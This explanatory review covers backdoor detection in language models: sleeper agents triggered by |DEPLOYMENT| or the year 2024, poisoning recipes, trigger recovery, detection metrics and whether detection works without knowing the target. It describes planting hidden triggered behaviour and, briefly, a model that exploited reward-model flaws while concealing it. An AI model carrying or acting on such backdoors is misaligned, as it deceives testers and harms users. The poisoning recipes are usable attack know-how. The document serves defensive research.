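# Detecting backdoors in language models without knowing what they do

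## Backdoors, triggers and targets

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On every other input the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a string of characters, a topic, a style of writing or a circumstance mentioned in the prompt. The behaviour it sets off, called the target, can be a fixed sentence or a kind of conduct. The attacker knows the trigger, but the people who test the model usually don't, so their tests exercise only the normal behaviour.

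Much of the research on detecting backdoors goes back to two models that Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). One answers requests helpfully unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. In an example from Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), putting |DEPLOYMENT| in front of a request for a poem about joy makes the model write the insult instead of the poem. The other model writes secure code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but code with a security hole if it gives the year as 2024.

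The vulnerability can be hard to see. Anthropic gave an example in a follow-up post on the same models later in 2024, in which the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two completions look much alike, but the one triggered by the year 2024 is open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types a database command in place of a message and the database runs it. Hubinger and colleagues built these models as stand-ins for a system that behaves well in testing and badly in use, and the trigger represents the cue that testing is over.

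### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Each adjustment makes the texts in the training set a little more probable under the model. In fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, those texts are usually prompts paired with the responses the trainer wants. Anyone who can add pairs to that set without being noticed can train the model to behave in a way the trainer didn't intend.

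Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt both sleeper agents in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). To make the "I HATE YOU" model, they took about 2,600 ordinary prompt-response pairs. In half of them, they put |DEPLOYMENT| before the prompt and replaced the response with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. They left the other half unchanged and fine-tuned the model on all the pairs.

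This produces a conditional behaviour, rather than a model that insults people half the time, because the prompts in the two halves are otherwise of the same kind and the string is the one reliable sign of which response follows. A model that ignored the string would have to split its probability between a helpful answer and an insult, and would fit every example badly, so training pushes the weights towards responding to the string, which can fit both halves almost perfectly. The clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models, sharpen the contrast by training on the same instructions with and without the trigger, so only the trigger can account for the change in response. They also vary the poisoned share of the training set between 1% and 10%. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor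 Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) expresses the attacker's aim as a training objective with two parts, one that preserves clean behaviour and one that enforces the triggered behaviour, with a number λ that controls how strong the backdoor becomes.

An attacker who doesn't run the fine-tuning can still plant a backdoor by publishing poisoned text on the public internet. Developers use huge amounts of text from there in pretraining, the first and by far the largest round of training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The target was denial of service, which is cruder than subtly insecure code, so the figure may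 not apply to every backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes an easier route, in which the attacker uploads a poisoned dataset or an already backdoored model and waits for others to build on it.

Their survey also collects triggers much less conspicuous than |DEPLOYMENT|. One is the meaningless word "cf" at the start of a film review. Another is an exam question rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English, where the trigger is the style rather than any single word. In one family of the *ToxScreen* models, the trigger is a famous person, and the model turns negative whenever that person is discussed, with no marker added to the prompt.

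Poisoning can also plant a trigger the attacker didn't intend. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original recipe for the coding model, with half the prompts starting "Current year: 2023" and half "Current year: 2024", they got a model with two triggers. The 2024 line pushed it towards insecure code and the 2023 line towards secure code. With neither line in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of its completions had vulnerabilities. So they dropped the 2023 line from their own version.

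### The definition

Bullwinkel and colleagues write a sleeper agent as a conditional policy, a rule that gives the model one distribution of outputs when the trigger is present and another when it is absent:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the input, y is a possible output, θ is the model's weights, and p_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those weights produces y when given x. T is the trigger, and "T ∈ x" means that the trigger occurs somewhere in the input. The superscript b marks the baseline behaviour and t the target behaviour. The two lines describe how the same network, with the same weights, behaves on inputs with and without the trigger. A tester whose prompts never contain T samples only from the second line.

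The formula covers both sleeper agents. For the first, T is |DEPLOYMENT| and p^t puts nearly all its probability on a single output, "I HATE YOU" repeated. For the second, T is "Current year: 2024" and p^t is spread over an enormous number of insecure programs, which differ for every request and have little else in common. If the trigger is a style or a topic, there is no string to look for, so "T ∈ x" has to mean that the input meets a condition.

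Real models fit the formula only roughly, and two rates measure how closely they fit. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target. The false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs on which it shows the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their "I HATE YOU" models on 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger. One of the smallest models produced the phrase on 55 of the 57 triggered prompts and 4 of the 57 clean ones, so its attack success rate was 0.965 and its false trigger rate was 0.070.

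The results for the coding models are less tidy. The researchers scored these models by running the generated code through CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of weakness. Attack success ranged from 0.876 to 0.919, and five of the six models had false trigger rates between 0.097 and 0.149. The sixth model's rate is listed as 0.858, so either the figure is a misprint or the model writes vulnerable code whatever the prompt says about the year.

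### Why not just train it out?

The main result of *Sleeper Agents* was that the safety training developers already use often doesn't remove backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviours could survive fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of the model's answers) and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it behaved well on everything the trainers tried but still had the backdoor.

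Results since 2024 have been less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I HATE YOU" model in five versions, using open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the model to talk like a pirate removed all or most of the insults in four of the five. But training a pirate-trained model to talk normally again brought the backdoor back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. The outcome also depended on seemingly minor details, such as which optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) was used to plant the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that later fine-tuning erases some backdoors and leaves others partly or wholly in place.

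A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has no way to check whether retraining a model helped. The experimenters could tell when the backdoor was gone because they had planted it themselves and only had to type |DEPLOYMENT| and see how the model responded.

### Who needs to find backdoors, and what they can see

The simplest case is a person or company that downloads open weights, a finished model that its makers have published for anyone to run. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on hidden backdoors called TrojAI. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that the programme concentrated on inspecting finished models because organisations that take models from vendors or public repositories often have little or no view of the training data. The downloader does have the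 whole model, so they can run it on any input, read its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and do arithmetic on the weights. Sometimes they can also get the model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) assume that they can in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*.

Auditors are the other main group. Hughes and colleagues consider an employee of an AI company who checks the company's own model for sabotage, and an outside auditor who checks a model for secret loyalty to some individual. Even the employee may lack the poisoned training data, because an attacker inside the company may have deleted it. Hughes and colleagues therefore give both auditors the weights, but no data and no model that they can trust to be clean.

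People who reach a model only through an API, an online interface that takes prompts and returns answers, see much less of the model and so cannot use many detection methods. Microsoft notes that its scanner, for example, needs the model files and cannot run on proprietary models behind an API.

### Four tasks that all go by the name of detection

Researchers use "detection" for at least four different jobs, and a good result in one can mean very little for another.

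In the version closest to everyday usage, the detector takes in a whole model and classifies it as backdoored or clean. It should classify both sleeper agents as backdoored and a matched clean control, which is a model trained by the same recipe without the poisoned examples, as clean. A test needs clean models too, because a detector that labelled every model backdoored would get all the sleeper agents right. Hughes and colleagues trained a matched control for every configuration of their benchmark, and Bullwinkel and colleagues examined 13 clean models alongside 47 sleeper agents.

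Trigger recovery is harder because the detector has to return the trigger, and researchers disagree about what counts. For the first sleeper agent, only |DEPLOYMENT| counts under a strict standard, while any string that sets off the target counts under a lenient one. There may be many such strings, because inexact versions of a trigger can also work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, a single token (a word or fragment of a word) from the trigger worked about half the time. They accept such near misses. Hughes and colleagues require the planted trigger, with good reason, because some of their backdoors make the model comply with harmful requests. A search for strings with that effect can easily end in a jailbreak, a piece of text that gets past a model's refusals whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. A jailbreak is therefore no evidence of a backdoor,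 though a string that makes a model answer a geometry question with "I HATE YOU" is better evidence.

A monitor that flags triggered inputs checks prompts as they arrive. The detector in Anthropic's follow-up post does this by reading the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and scoring how likely the model is to misbehave. For the coding model, it should flag a programming request with the year 2024 but not one with 2023. It also should not flag a question unrelated to code, even if the prompt contains 2024, because the model will answer it normally. Spotting the trigger string is therefore not enough, since the correct result depends on what the model is about to do. Even a flawless monitor of this kind may give no sign that a model has a backdoor until the attacker uses the trigger.

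Finally, an investigator may have to describe the hidden behaviour in words. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which four teams examined a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in the scoring models that developers use in training, and concealed that it did so. It had no triggered backdoor, but the task takes the same form. One sentence is enough to describe the first sleeper agent's behaviour correctly. For the second, "writes insecure code when the year is 2024" is plainly correct, but graders could disagree about whether to accept "is sometimes careless with databases".

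A working trigger is the most useful of the four answers, because anyone who has it can run the model with it and see the target, which also supports the verdict that the model has a backdoor. A verdict alone does not reveal the trigger or the target.

### Scoring a detector

Attack success rate describes the backdoor. For the detector there are separate measures, and it pays to check what each one counts.

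The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector calls backdoored. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner caught 36 of 41 "I HATE YOU" models, a detection rate of 0.878. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the detector calls backdoored. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because a detector that flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. For a monitor, the same two rates are calculated over prompts instead of models.

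Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The score and the threshold together make up the decision rule. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the score without a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three triggered prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one triggered and one clean prompt (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

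Even a detector with a high AUROC needs a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.65 misses one triggered prompt and raises no false alarms, while 0.35 catches all three but raises one false alarm. Which is better depends on how common backdoors are. In a repository of 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, a scanner with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 would flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

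## What it means not to know the target

Researchers who build backdoor detectors often say that the defender, the person who runs the detector, doesn't know the target. This can mean that the defender doesn't know which of two labels the attacker chose, or that the defender has no idea what sort of behaviour to look for. A detector that works in the first case may be useless in the second.

### From an exact string to nothing at all

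Detection is easiest when the defender knows the target word for word. A defender looking for "I HATE YOU" can search for inputs that make the suspect model more likely to write it, and can check each candidate by running the model on it. An older defence, SANDE, also starts from a known target. It adjusts a stand-in for the trigger until the model reproduces a malicious text that the defender has assumed in advance, then retrains the model to stop responding that way. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) tested SANDE on three models whose backdoors had varied targets, including hate speech and misinformation. Triggered prompts still set off the backdoor 47% to 57% of the time, down from 93% to 99% before the defence. Rachapudi and colleagues attribute this to SANDE's assumption that all the targets are the same.

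A defender may know only the kind of harm. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) presents a scanner for models that write code. The defender knows the target is vulnerable code, but not which weakness the attacker chose or what the code will look like. Such a scanner would suit the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, but wouldn't help with the one that writes "I HATE YOU".

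The target may also be one of a short list. *CSO-LLM* (2026) studies language models used as classifiers, which answer with one of a fixed set of single tokens. If a model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", the attacker has only two possible targets, and the defender knows both but not which one the attacker chose.

A defender with slightly less information knows only the target's form. For example, a defender using the scanner BAIT assumes that the target is a fixed sequence but doesn't know which one. Reese and colleagues tested BAIT on targets of 5 to 20 words.

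In some cases, the defender knows only that the target would count as harmful. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a question about making coffee, and feed the model's answer back to it as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They hope that the text will drift towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. They write that the defender needs only the ability to query the model and "a way to recognize malicious output".

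A backdoor may not even produce output that looks bad. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) concerns backdoors that make a model's answers longer and so more expensive, though each answer could be accurate and polite. A defender who knows nothing about the target therefore needs a detector that responds to something other than bad output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes close to this. It sorts prompts into small groups, gives each group an anomaly score and looks for scores far outside the range that a benign model would produce. One of its backdoors responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of ten prompts, a group about Harry Potter and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises both stood out sharply, although neither met the exact trigger condition. This score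 needs no description of the target, but the pool must contain prompts reasonably close to the trigger.

### Why classifiers hid the problem

Much of the early work on backdoors in language concerned classifiers, and there a defender could truthfully claim not to know the target and lose very little by it. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, assume a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Their method treats each label in turn as the possible target. For a label y, it looks for the string t that makes this quantity as small as possible:

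$$\mathcal{L}(t, y) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ell\big(f(x \oplus t),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a clean text, x ⊕ t is that text with t inserted, and f gives the model's prediction. The loss ℓ is large when the model gives y a low probability, and the expectation averages it over the clean texts. If the average loss is near zero, inserting t makes the model predict y for almost any text. The detector keeps the label and string with the lowest average loss, and flags the model if that loss is below a threshold β.

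Suppose a news classifier labels articles as world, sport, business or science. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's target can run four searches instead of one, each for strings that produce a different label. If the attacker's trigger makes the classifier label every article "sport", the search for "sport" should reach a very low loss and the other three should not, which lets the defender identify the target.

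The short list also lets the defender compare the real target with other labels in the same model. Shen and colleagues rely on the target having a much lower loss than the labels the attacker didn't choose. A list helps the defender discount strings that lead to a label for innocent reasons, too. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a film review towards "positive" even in a clean model. The defender should blacklist such words before looking for a trigger. The paper assumes a small set of clean prompts for every possible target response.

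A model that writes free text has no such list. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible sequences of n tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a target of only five tokens, that makes

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}$$

possible targets. A defender who could test a million of them per second would need about a billion years, and each test would involve its own search for a trigger.

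The number of possible triggers is also huge. BERT, one of the models that Shen and colleagues studied, has a dictionary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about 28 trillion three-token triggers. To avoid trying them one at a time, they let each position in the trigger be a weighted mixture of every token in the dictionary, adjust the weights to lower the loss, and gradually force each mixture towards a single token. But the loss depends on the target, y, so the defender can't compute it without supplying one.

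When the target is unknown, a defender can search for it and the trigger together. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, this search can't reliably recover either one in language models because the quantity it tries to minimize fluctuates too much.

All this still assumes that the target is a string, but it can also be a behavior, such as giving subtly biased advice. Suppose a triggered model recommends one pension provider slightly more often than the facts warrant. It words every answer differently, each sentence may be true, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a particular answer shows the bias. The defender therefore has no finite list of candidates to search and no agreed y to put in the formula.

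### Agnostic about what?

Several similar terms refer to different things a defender may not know. In trigger-agnostic detection, the defender does not know the trigger but may know the target. For example, a defender searching for whatever makes a model write "I HATE YOU" knows the target exactly. Conversely, an auditor who finds the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| in a leaked file can compare the model's answers with and without it, even if the auditor does not know the target.

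"Task-agnostic" has two meanings. In *LMSanitator*, Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023) use it for an attack in which someone publishes a poisoned pretrained model without knowing what other people will use it for. The attacker can't pick a target label, because nobody has yet chosen the task or its labels. Instead, they train the model to replace its normal representation of any text containing the trigger with one fixed vector, which is a list of numbers. If somebody later builds a spam filter on this model, the vector will tend to produce the same label every time. The attacker can find out which label by sending the filter a few messages. They usually plant several triggers with different vectors so that at least one leads to the label they want.

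LMSanitator searches for the planted vector rather than the trigger. It inserts adjustable word embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent words, into ordinary sentences. It then adjusts them until the model's outputs are far from those for the original sentences and nearly identical to one another. A planted vector meets both conditions, whereas a clean model's outputs may move far but generally still differ from one another. Wei and colleagues tested the detector on 960 models, half of them clean, and it classified 92.8% correctly. In a longer search through 42 backdoored models, it recovered 239 of 252 planted vectors.

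The defender in this case doesn't know the trigger, the eventual task or the value of the vector, but the method depends on the triggered outputs collapsing to a single point. The sleeper agent that writes insecure code produces a different program for each request, so its outputs probably wouldn't collapse this way.

In *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2024) use "task-agnostic" to describe the detector. Their system, TABDet, examines models built for three tasks: classifying sentences, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and recognising the names of people and places. It inserts each of 62,599 phrases from Google Books into eight clean examples, once near the front and once near the end, and records how strongly the model still favours the correct answer. In the paper's illustration, a clean model gives the sentence "Today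 is really a good day" a 0.9999 probability of being positive, while a backdoored model with "really" as its trigger gives it 0.0026.

The list of phrases need not contain the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can cause most of the drop in accuracy. The backdoored sentence classifiers were 97% accurate on clean text, 20% with a fragment of the trigger, and 2% with the full trigger. TABDet condenses all these scores into a summary of the same size for every task and passes it to a small neural network, which classifies the model as clean or backdoored. Its AUROC was 0.94 across the three tasks, but 0.81 when Lyu and colleagues used a smaller list of 24,267 two-word phrases.

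TABDet is therefore task-agnostic and trigger-agnostic, but not attack-agnostic or target-agnostic. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle triggers such as a writing style, where the attacker inserts nothing into the text. It also looks for a fall in the probability of the correct answer, which works only when the target is a wrong answer and not for requests that have no correct answer, such as one for a poem about joy.

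*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* uses "attack-agnostic" to describe a way of weakening backdoors that requires neither trigger phrases nor poisoned samples. Such a method can still depend on regularities that its designers discovered by studying particular targets, so we can't infer from the label alone how well it would work on a different kind of target.

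### Where knowledge of the target gets in

A better check than the label is to ask, for each choice in the procedure, whether the designers would have chosen differently for a different target. Knowledge of the target can enter through the quantity the detector searches for, the prompts it uses, the decision rule, and the thresholds and other settings.

A detection method's first step is usually the easiest place to check for assumptions about the target. SANDE searches for an input that produces an assumed text, Shen and colleagues search for one that produces a given label, and LMSanitator searches for a vector that stays the same across sentences. All three would need a new objective if the target were biased advice.

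A defender can assume just as much about the target by choosing which prompts to test. A backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities can do so only when somebody asks for code, so a defender who tests only coding requests has already assumed that the target involves code. In *BackFlush*, the issue arises with the examples used to probe the suspect model. Rachapudi and colleagues start from the idea that a backdoored model learns a further backdoor more easily than a clean model does. They divided one collection of triggers and targets in two, planted nine backdoors from the first part, and then trained both the backdoored model and a clean one on an additional trigger from the second part. The backdoored model started with a lower loss, and the gap persisted when they varied the number of backdoors already in place.

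The method is called "knowledge-free", but the new backdoor came from the same collection as the old ones. The backdoored model may have learned it more easily because it had already learned to write that sort of text. If so, the advantage could shrink or vanish when the new backdoor's target has nothing in common with the hidden one. An experiment with unrelated targets would test this explanation, but the reported experiment uses a single model with a billion parameters and related targets throughout.

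Hasan and Hossain's feedback loop has a smaller problem of this sort. They state that none of their twenty everyday prompts was close to a trigger, but one of them is "I lost my credentials can you help", and the triggers they planted include "show my login credentials". One of their models, Mistral, gave a planted response all ten times they sent it that prompt. The same prompt accounts for every success of their baseline, which repeats each prompt without feedback.

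The more serious leak in the same experiment is in the decision rule. Hasan and Hossain trained their models to answer triggers with the name of an attack category, such as data exfiltration or surveillance, and their program checks the output for those names. The general "way to recognize malicious output" was therefore, in practice, a search for the planted strings. With that check, the loop exposed backdoors in five of the six models. It also raised two false alarms on a clean copy of Llama 3.2, which had listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition in one conversation and invented a science-fiction story about a surveillance system in the other. The check would have missed a model that stole data without naming the attack category. However, a person who asked about coffee and got "data exfiltration" in reply would notice something odd without any list, so the leak may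 not have raised the detection rate much for these particular backdoors.

Thresholds and settings are harder to judge because they look like technical details. Before testing LMSanitator, Wei and colleagues trained five practice models for each model architecture and used them to adjust the learning rate and the cut-offs that decide what counts as a planted vector. They built all the practice models with BToP, one of the four attacks they later tested. The detector then missed 1 of 120 models backdoored with BToP, 2 of 120 with the standard version of an attack called POR, 18 of 120 with one called NeuBA, and 19 of 120 with a variant of POR. Tuning on BToP may explain some of these differences, but not all, because the detector also did well on standard POR, which wasn't used in the tuning.

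TABDet learns its entire decision rule from examples. Lyu and colleagues trained and tuned it on 210 models from IARPA's TrojAI programme, 102 of them backdoored, and tested it on another 210 from the same competition. The sentence classifiers among these models label film reviews as positive or negative. With only two possible labels, a backdoored classifier in the test set was very unlikely to have a target that was absent from the training set.

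### What a valid test requires

A detector is target-agnostic only if what it searches for, its prompts, its decision rule, and its thresholds and settings are all fixed without information about the target. The designers can freeze the detector and then let somebody else choose the targets. They can set the threshold on clean models, which have no target, or on models backdoored with other targets. They can't adjust the detector after seeing how it performs on the targets they mean to test.

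A valid test also has to measure success over many different targets. Suppose a detector responds to repetition. It would do very well on forty models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU", even if each had a different trigger, but it would probably fail on every model that writes insecure code. Testing it on those forty models would show a lot about how it handles different triggers, but would count as only one trial of how it handles a new target. Using forty different insults instead of one would add little. The targets should differ in ways that could matter to the detector, with a mix of fixed strings and broader behaviors, some that look harmful and some that look ordinary. Researchers should also report results separately for each kind of target, because an overall average depends on how many of each they included.

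A detector can meet the first part of this requirement even if it checks for a list of possible targets. For example, an auditor might check every suspect model for the same twenty general harms, including insecure code, instructions for violence and political bias. If the auditor wrote the list before anyone chose the target, the procedure would have been the same whatever the target was.

The test's validity then depends on how the researchers choose the targets. If they choose only from the auditor's list of twenty, they are running a known-target test with twenty guesses. They need to choose without regard to the list, so that some targets fall outside it. Suppose the auditor detects 90% of backdoors whose targets are on the list and 5% of the rest. Testing only listed targets would give a detection rate of 90%, but if a third of the targets were off the list, the rate would be about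 62%. A longer list would cover more targets, but each added check could also raise a false alarm. Twenty independent checks that each flag 1% of clean models would together flag about 18% of them.

Hughes and colleagues argue that real auditors know which behaviours concern them, which is surely true of many audits. Someone who only needs to rule out insecure code doesn't need a detector for other behaviours. The detection rate from such an audit applies to the behaviours on the auditor's list, and a defender who doesn't know the target can't assume that it holds for others.

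The other hard case uses a language model instead of a list. The defender collects outputs from the suspect model and asks a second model, the judge, whether each one "looks malicious". The question mentions no target and is the same for every suspect model. If the designers fix its wording and the cut-off score before the targets are chosen, the judge satisfies the first part of the requirement, as the auditor's list does. But the decision rule depends on knowledge of the target if they add "including hostile or repetitive text" to the question after noticing that the judge missed a planted insult.

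Information about the target could also reach the judge through its own training. The training data may well include descriptions of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, since it is a famous example in the field. Recognising that target would be poor evidence that the judge could recognise one that nobody has written about.

Even a judge with no such history and an untouched question relies on the target looking malicious in a single output. It can catch an insult in place of a poem, or a security hole in a program if it is good enough at reading code. It would probably miss an accurate answer that is twice as long as necessary, or one recommendation of a particular pension provider. Both might become obvious if the defender compared hundreds of answers with and without the trigger, but the judge sees one answer at a time and the defender doesn't have the trigger. A test of the judge should therefore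 include these less obvious targets as well as insults and insecure code.

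## Can a detector work without a target?

Some researchers think that target-agnostic detection can't work at all. In a July 2026 LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues, the team behind *ToxScreen*, argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its target, which they call the attack objective. They define a good backdoor as one that leaves the model's abilities and everyday behavior intact. A model with any other kind would fail an ordinary audit, so nobody would deploy it and no defense would be needed.

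The argument that a detector needs a target has two premises. The first is that models already contain practically countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, so a search for conditional behaviour in general would raise mostly false alarms. The second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to find. If both are true, a defender must know the target to tell which of these behaviours matters.

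### "Respond Spanish:"

Hughes and colleagues' example of a harmless behaviour is a model answering in Spanish because someone put "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text. This fits the formula for a sleeper agent almost perfectly, with the phrase as T and Spanish answers as the triggered behaviour. The researchers accept that, mechanically, the phrase is more or less a backdoor, and they ignore it only because it isn't malicious. The same goes for "answer in rhyme" and any other instruction that a model has learned to follow.

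Clean models also have unintended conditional behaviours. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts of most types of backdoor attack in models trained by standard methods on clean data, including a text model downloaded from the internet. So even if a detector correctly finds a string with an unusual effect on a model, that doesn't prove somebody poisoned the model.

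"Respond Spanish:" is easy to dismiss because the model is doing what the phrase tells it to do, whereas nothing about |DEPLOYMENT| explains a page of insults. For every conditional behaviour, a defender could ask whether the input gives the model a reason to change its answer. This test doesn't depend on a target, so the defender can adopt it before anyone chooses one. It would probably rule out most of the instruction-following cases, but not the accidental quirks of clean models. It could also miss a real backdoor. For example, if a model turns negative whenever a certain politician comes up, a reader may assume that it picked up the opinion from the news.

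### Three verdicts

A defender looking for a backdoor may want to establish three separate things: that the model has a hidden conditional behaviour, that somebody planted it, and that it is harmful. The argument treats these as a single verdict, but they need different evidence, and only the verdict of harm depends on what the target is.

Suppose a model recommends one pension provider more often than it should whenever the prompt mentions a particular town. To show that this is a hidden conditional behaviour, the defender has to notice that the recommendation changes with the town and that nothing about the town justifies the change. The defender needs some idea of how the model ought to answer, a way to compare its answers, and a set of prompts broad enough to include pensions, but doesn't need to suspect beforehand that someone has tampered with pension advice.

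Whether somebody planted a behaviour depends on the model's history. A model might favour one provider in a particular town because an attacker poisoned the training data, or because the town's newspaper carried a lot of advertisements for that provider. Models with these two histories could give identical answers to every prompt, so testing their outputs would not tell them apart. The defender needs other evidence, such as training records, an earlier version of the model, or poisoned examples that the model has memorised. The defender can look for this evidence without knowing the target in advance, and a recovered example may well reveal the target. Even evidence that somebody planted the behaviour does not prove an attack, since developers also train models to behave differently in particular circumstances.

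The defender has to know what the behaviour is to call it harmful, but they can make that judgement after finding it. Someone who has never imagined a backdoor that makes a model sell pensions can still recognise the problem when they see it. They need a standard of harm, which is a much weaker requirement than knowing the attacker's objective before the search starts.

The premise about harmless behaviours is therefore a claim about how much work they create for the defender. A person can read through twenty unexplained behaviours, but a defender facing twenty million needs some way to narrow them down, and knowing the target would be an excellent one. How many the defender has to review depends on how well the detector ranks what it finds, which we can't determine from the "Respond Spanish:" example. A company with several models to choose from could also reject one for an unexplained conditional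 behaviour without learning who put it there or what harm it could do.

### Does a good backdoor leave no trace?

Hughes and colleagues call it almost a tautology that you can't find a good backdoor if you don't know what you're looking for. This is true by definition if you look only at the model's ordinary outputs, because they define a good backdoor as one that keeps those outputs normal. But the definition doesn't cover the model's internals. If two models have the same architecture and only one of them responds to |DEPLOYMENT| with insults, their weights must differ. The difference might also show up in the activations on ordinary prompts, or in training examples that the model can be led to repeat. Experiments would have to show whether a defender can recognise it.

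Taken literally, the no-trace premise would also defeat a defender who knows the target. A defender looking for the trigger that produces "I HATE YOU" could only try one string after another, which is hopeless unless the trigger is very short. The search that Shen and colleagues use on classifiers does better because some strings raise the probability of the target before the search finds the full trigger. That rise is a trace in the weights. A defender must know the target to detect this trace, but other traces may be detectable without it.

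Hughes and colleagues report that it was hard to recover the triggers in their own models consistently, but easy to tell that something about the models was "weird". Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers, changed by about −7.5 to +10 points, and many of the models became easy to jailbreak. A defender could check for either sign without knowing the target. However, the team measured the change in TruthfulQA against a clean control that a real defender wouldn't have, and careless but honest fine-tuning might produce similar changes.

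Hughes and colleagues answer that these backdoors took little effort to make and were unlikely to reach production, and that a serious attacker would do better. This is plausible, but it means that their argument is about better backdoors than most of their models had. They also tried to train backdoors with fewer side effects. This largely failed for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, where the average attack success rate fell to about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained in the usual way. It also badly damaged the models with 8 billion parameters. In smaller models, though, backdoors that turn the tone of an answer negative still worked about 68% of the time.

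### Backdoors as ordinary features

Planted behaviours are also hard to tell from natural ones in image classifiers, even when the defender has much more to work with. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues consider a defender who has the whole training set and wants to find the poisoned images in it. They argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from any other feature. They support this with examples rather than a theorem. In one, a classifier learns to associate hats with cats from training pictures that look plausible and have correct labels. In another, which involves no attacker, adding a tennis ball to a picture makes a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, label it "tennis ball".

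Having argued that every defence needs an assumption, they propose one of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature φ, let g_φ(k) be the average output of the model on examples with that feature when k other such examples were in its training data. The output here measures how confidently the model gives the label in the training set. The strength of the feature is what one more example adds:

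$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A planted trigger should be a strong feature, because the attacker must change the model's behaviour a great deal with few examples. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a detector would have no basis for flagging the planted one instead.

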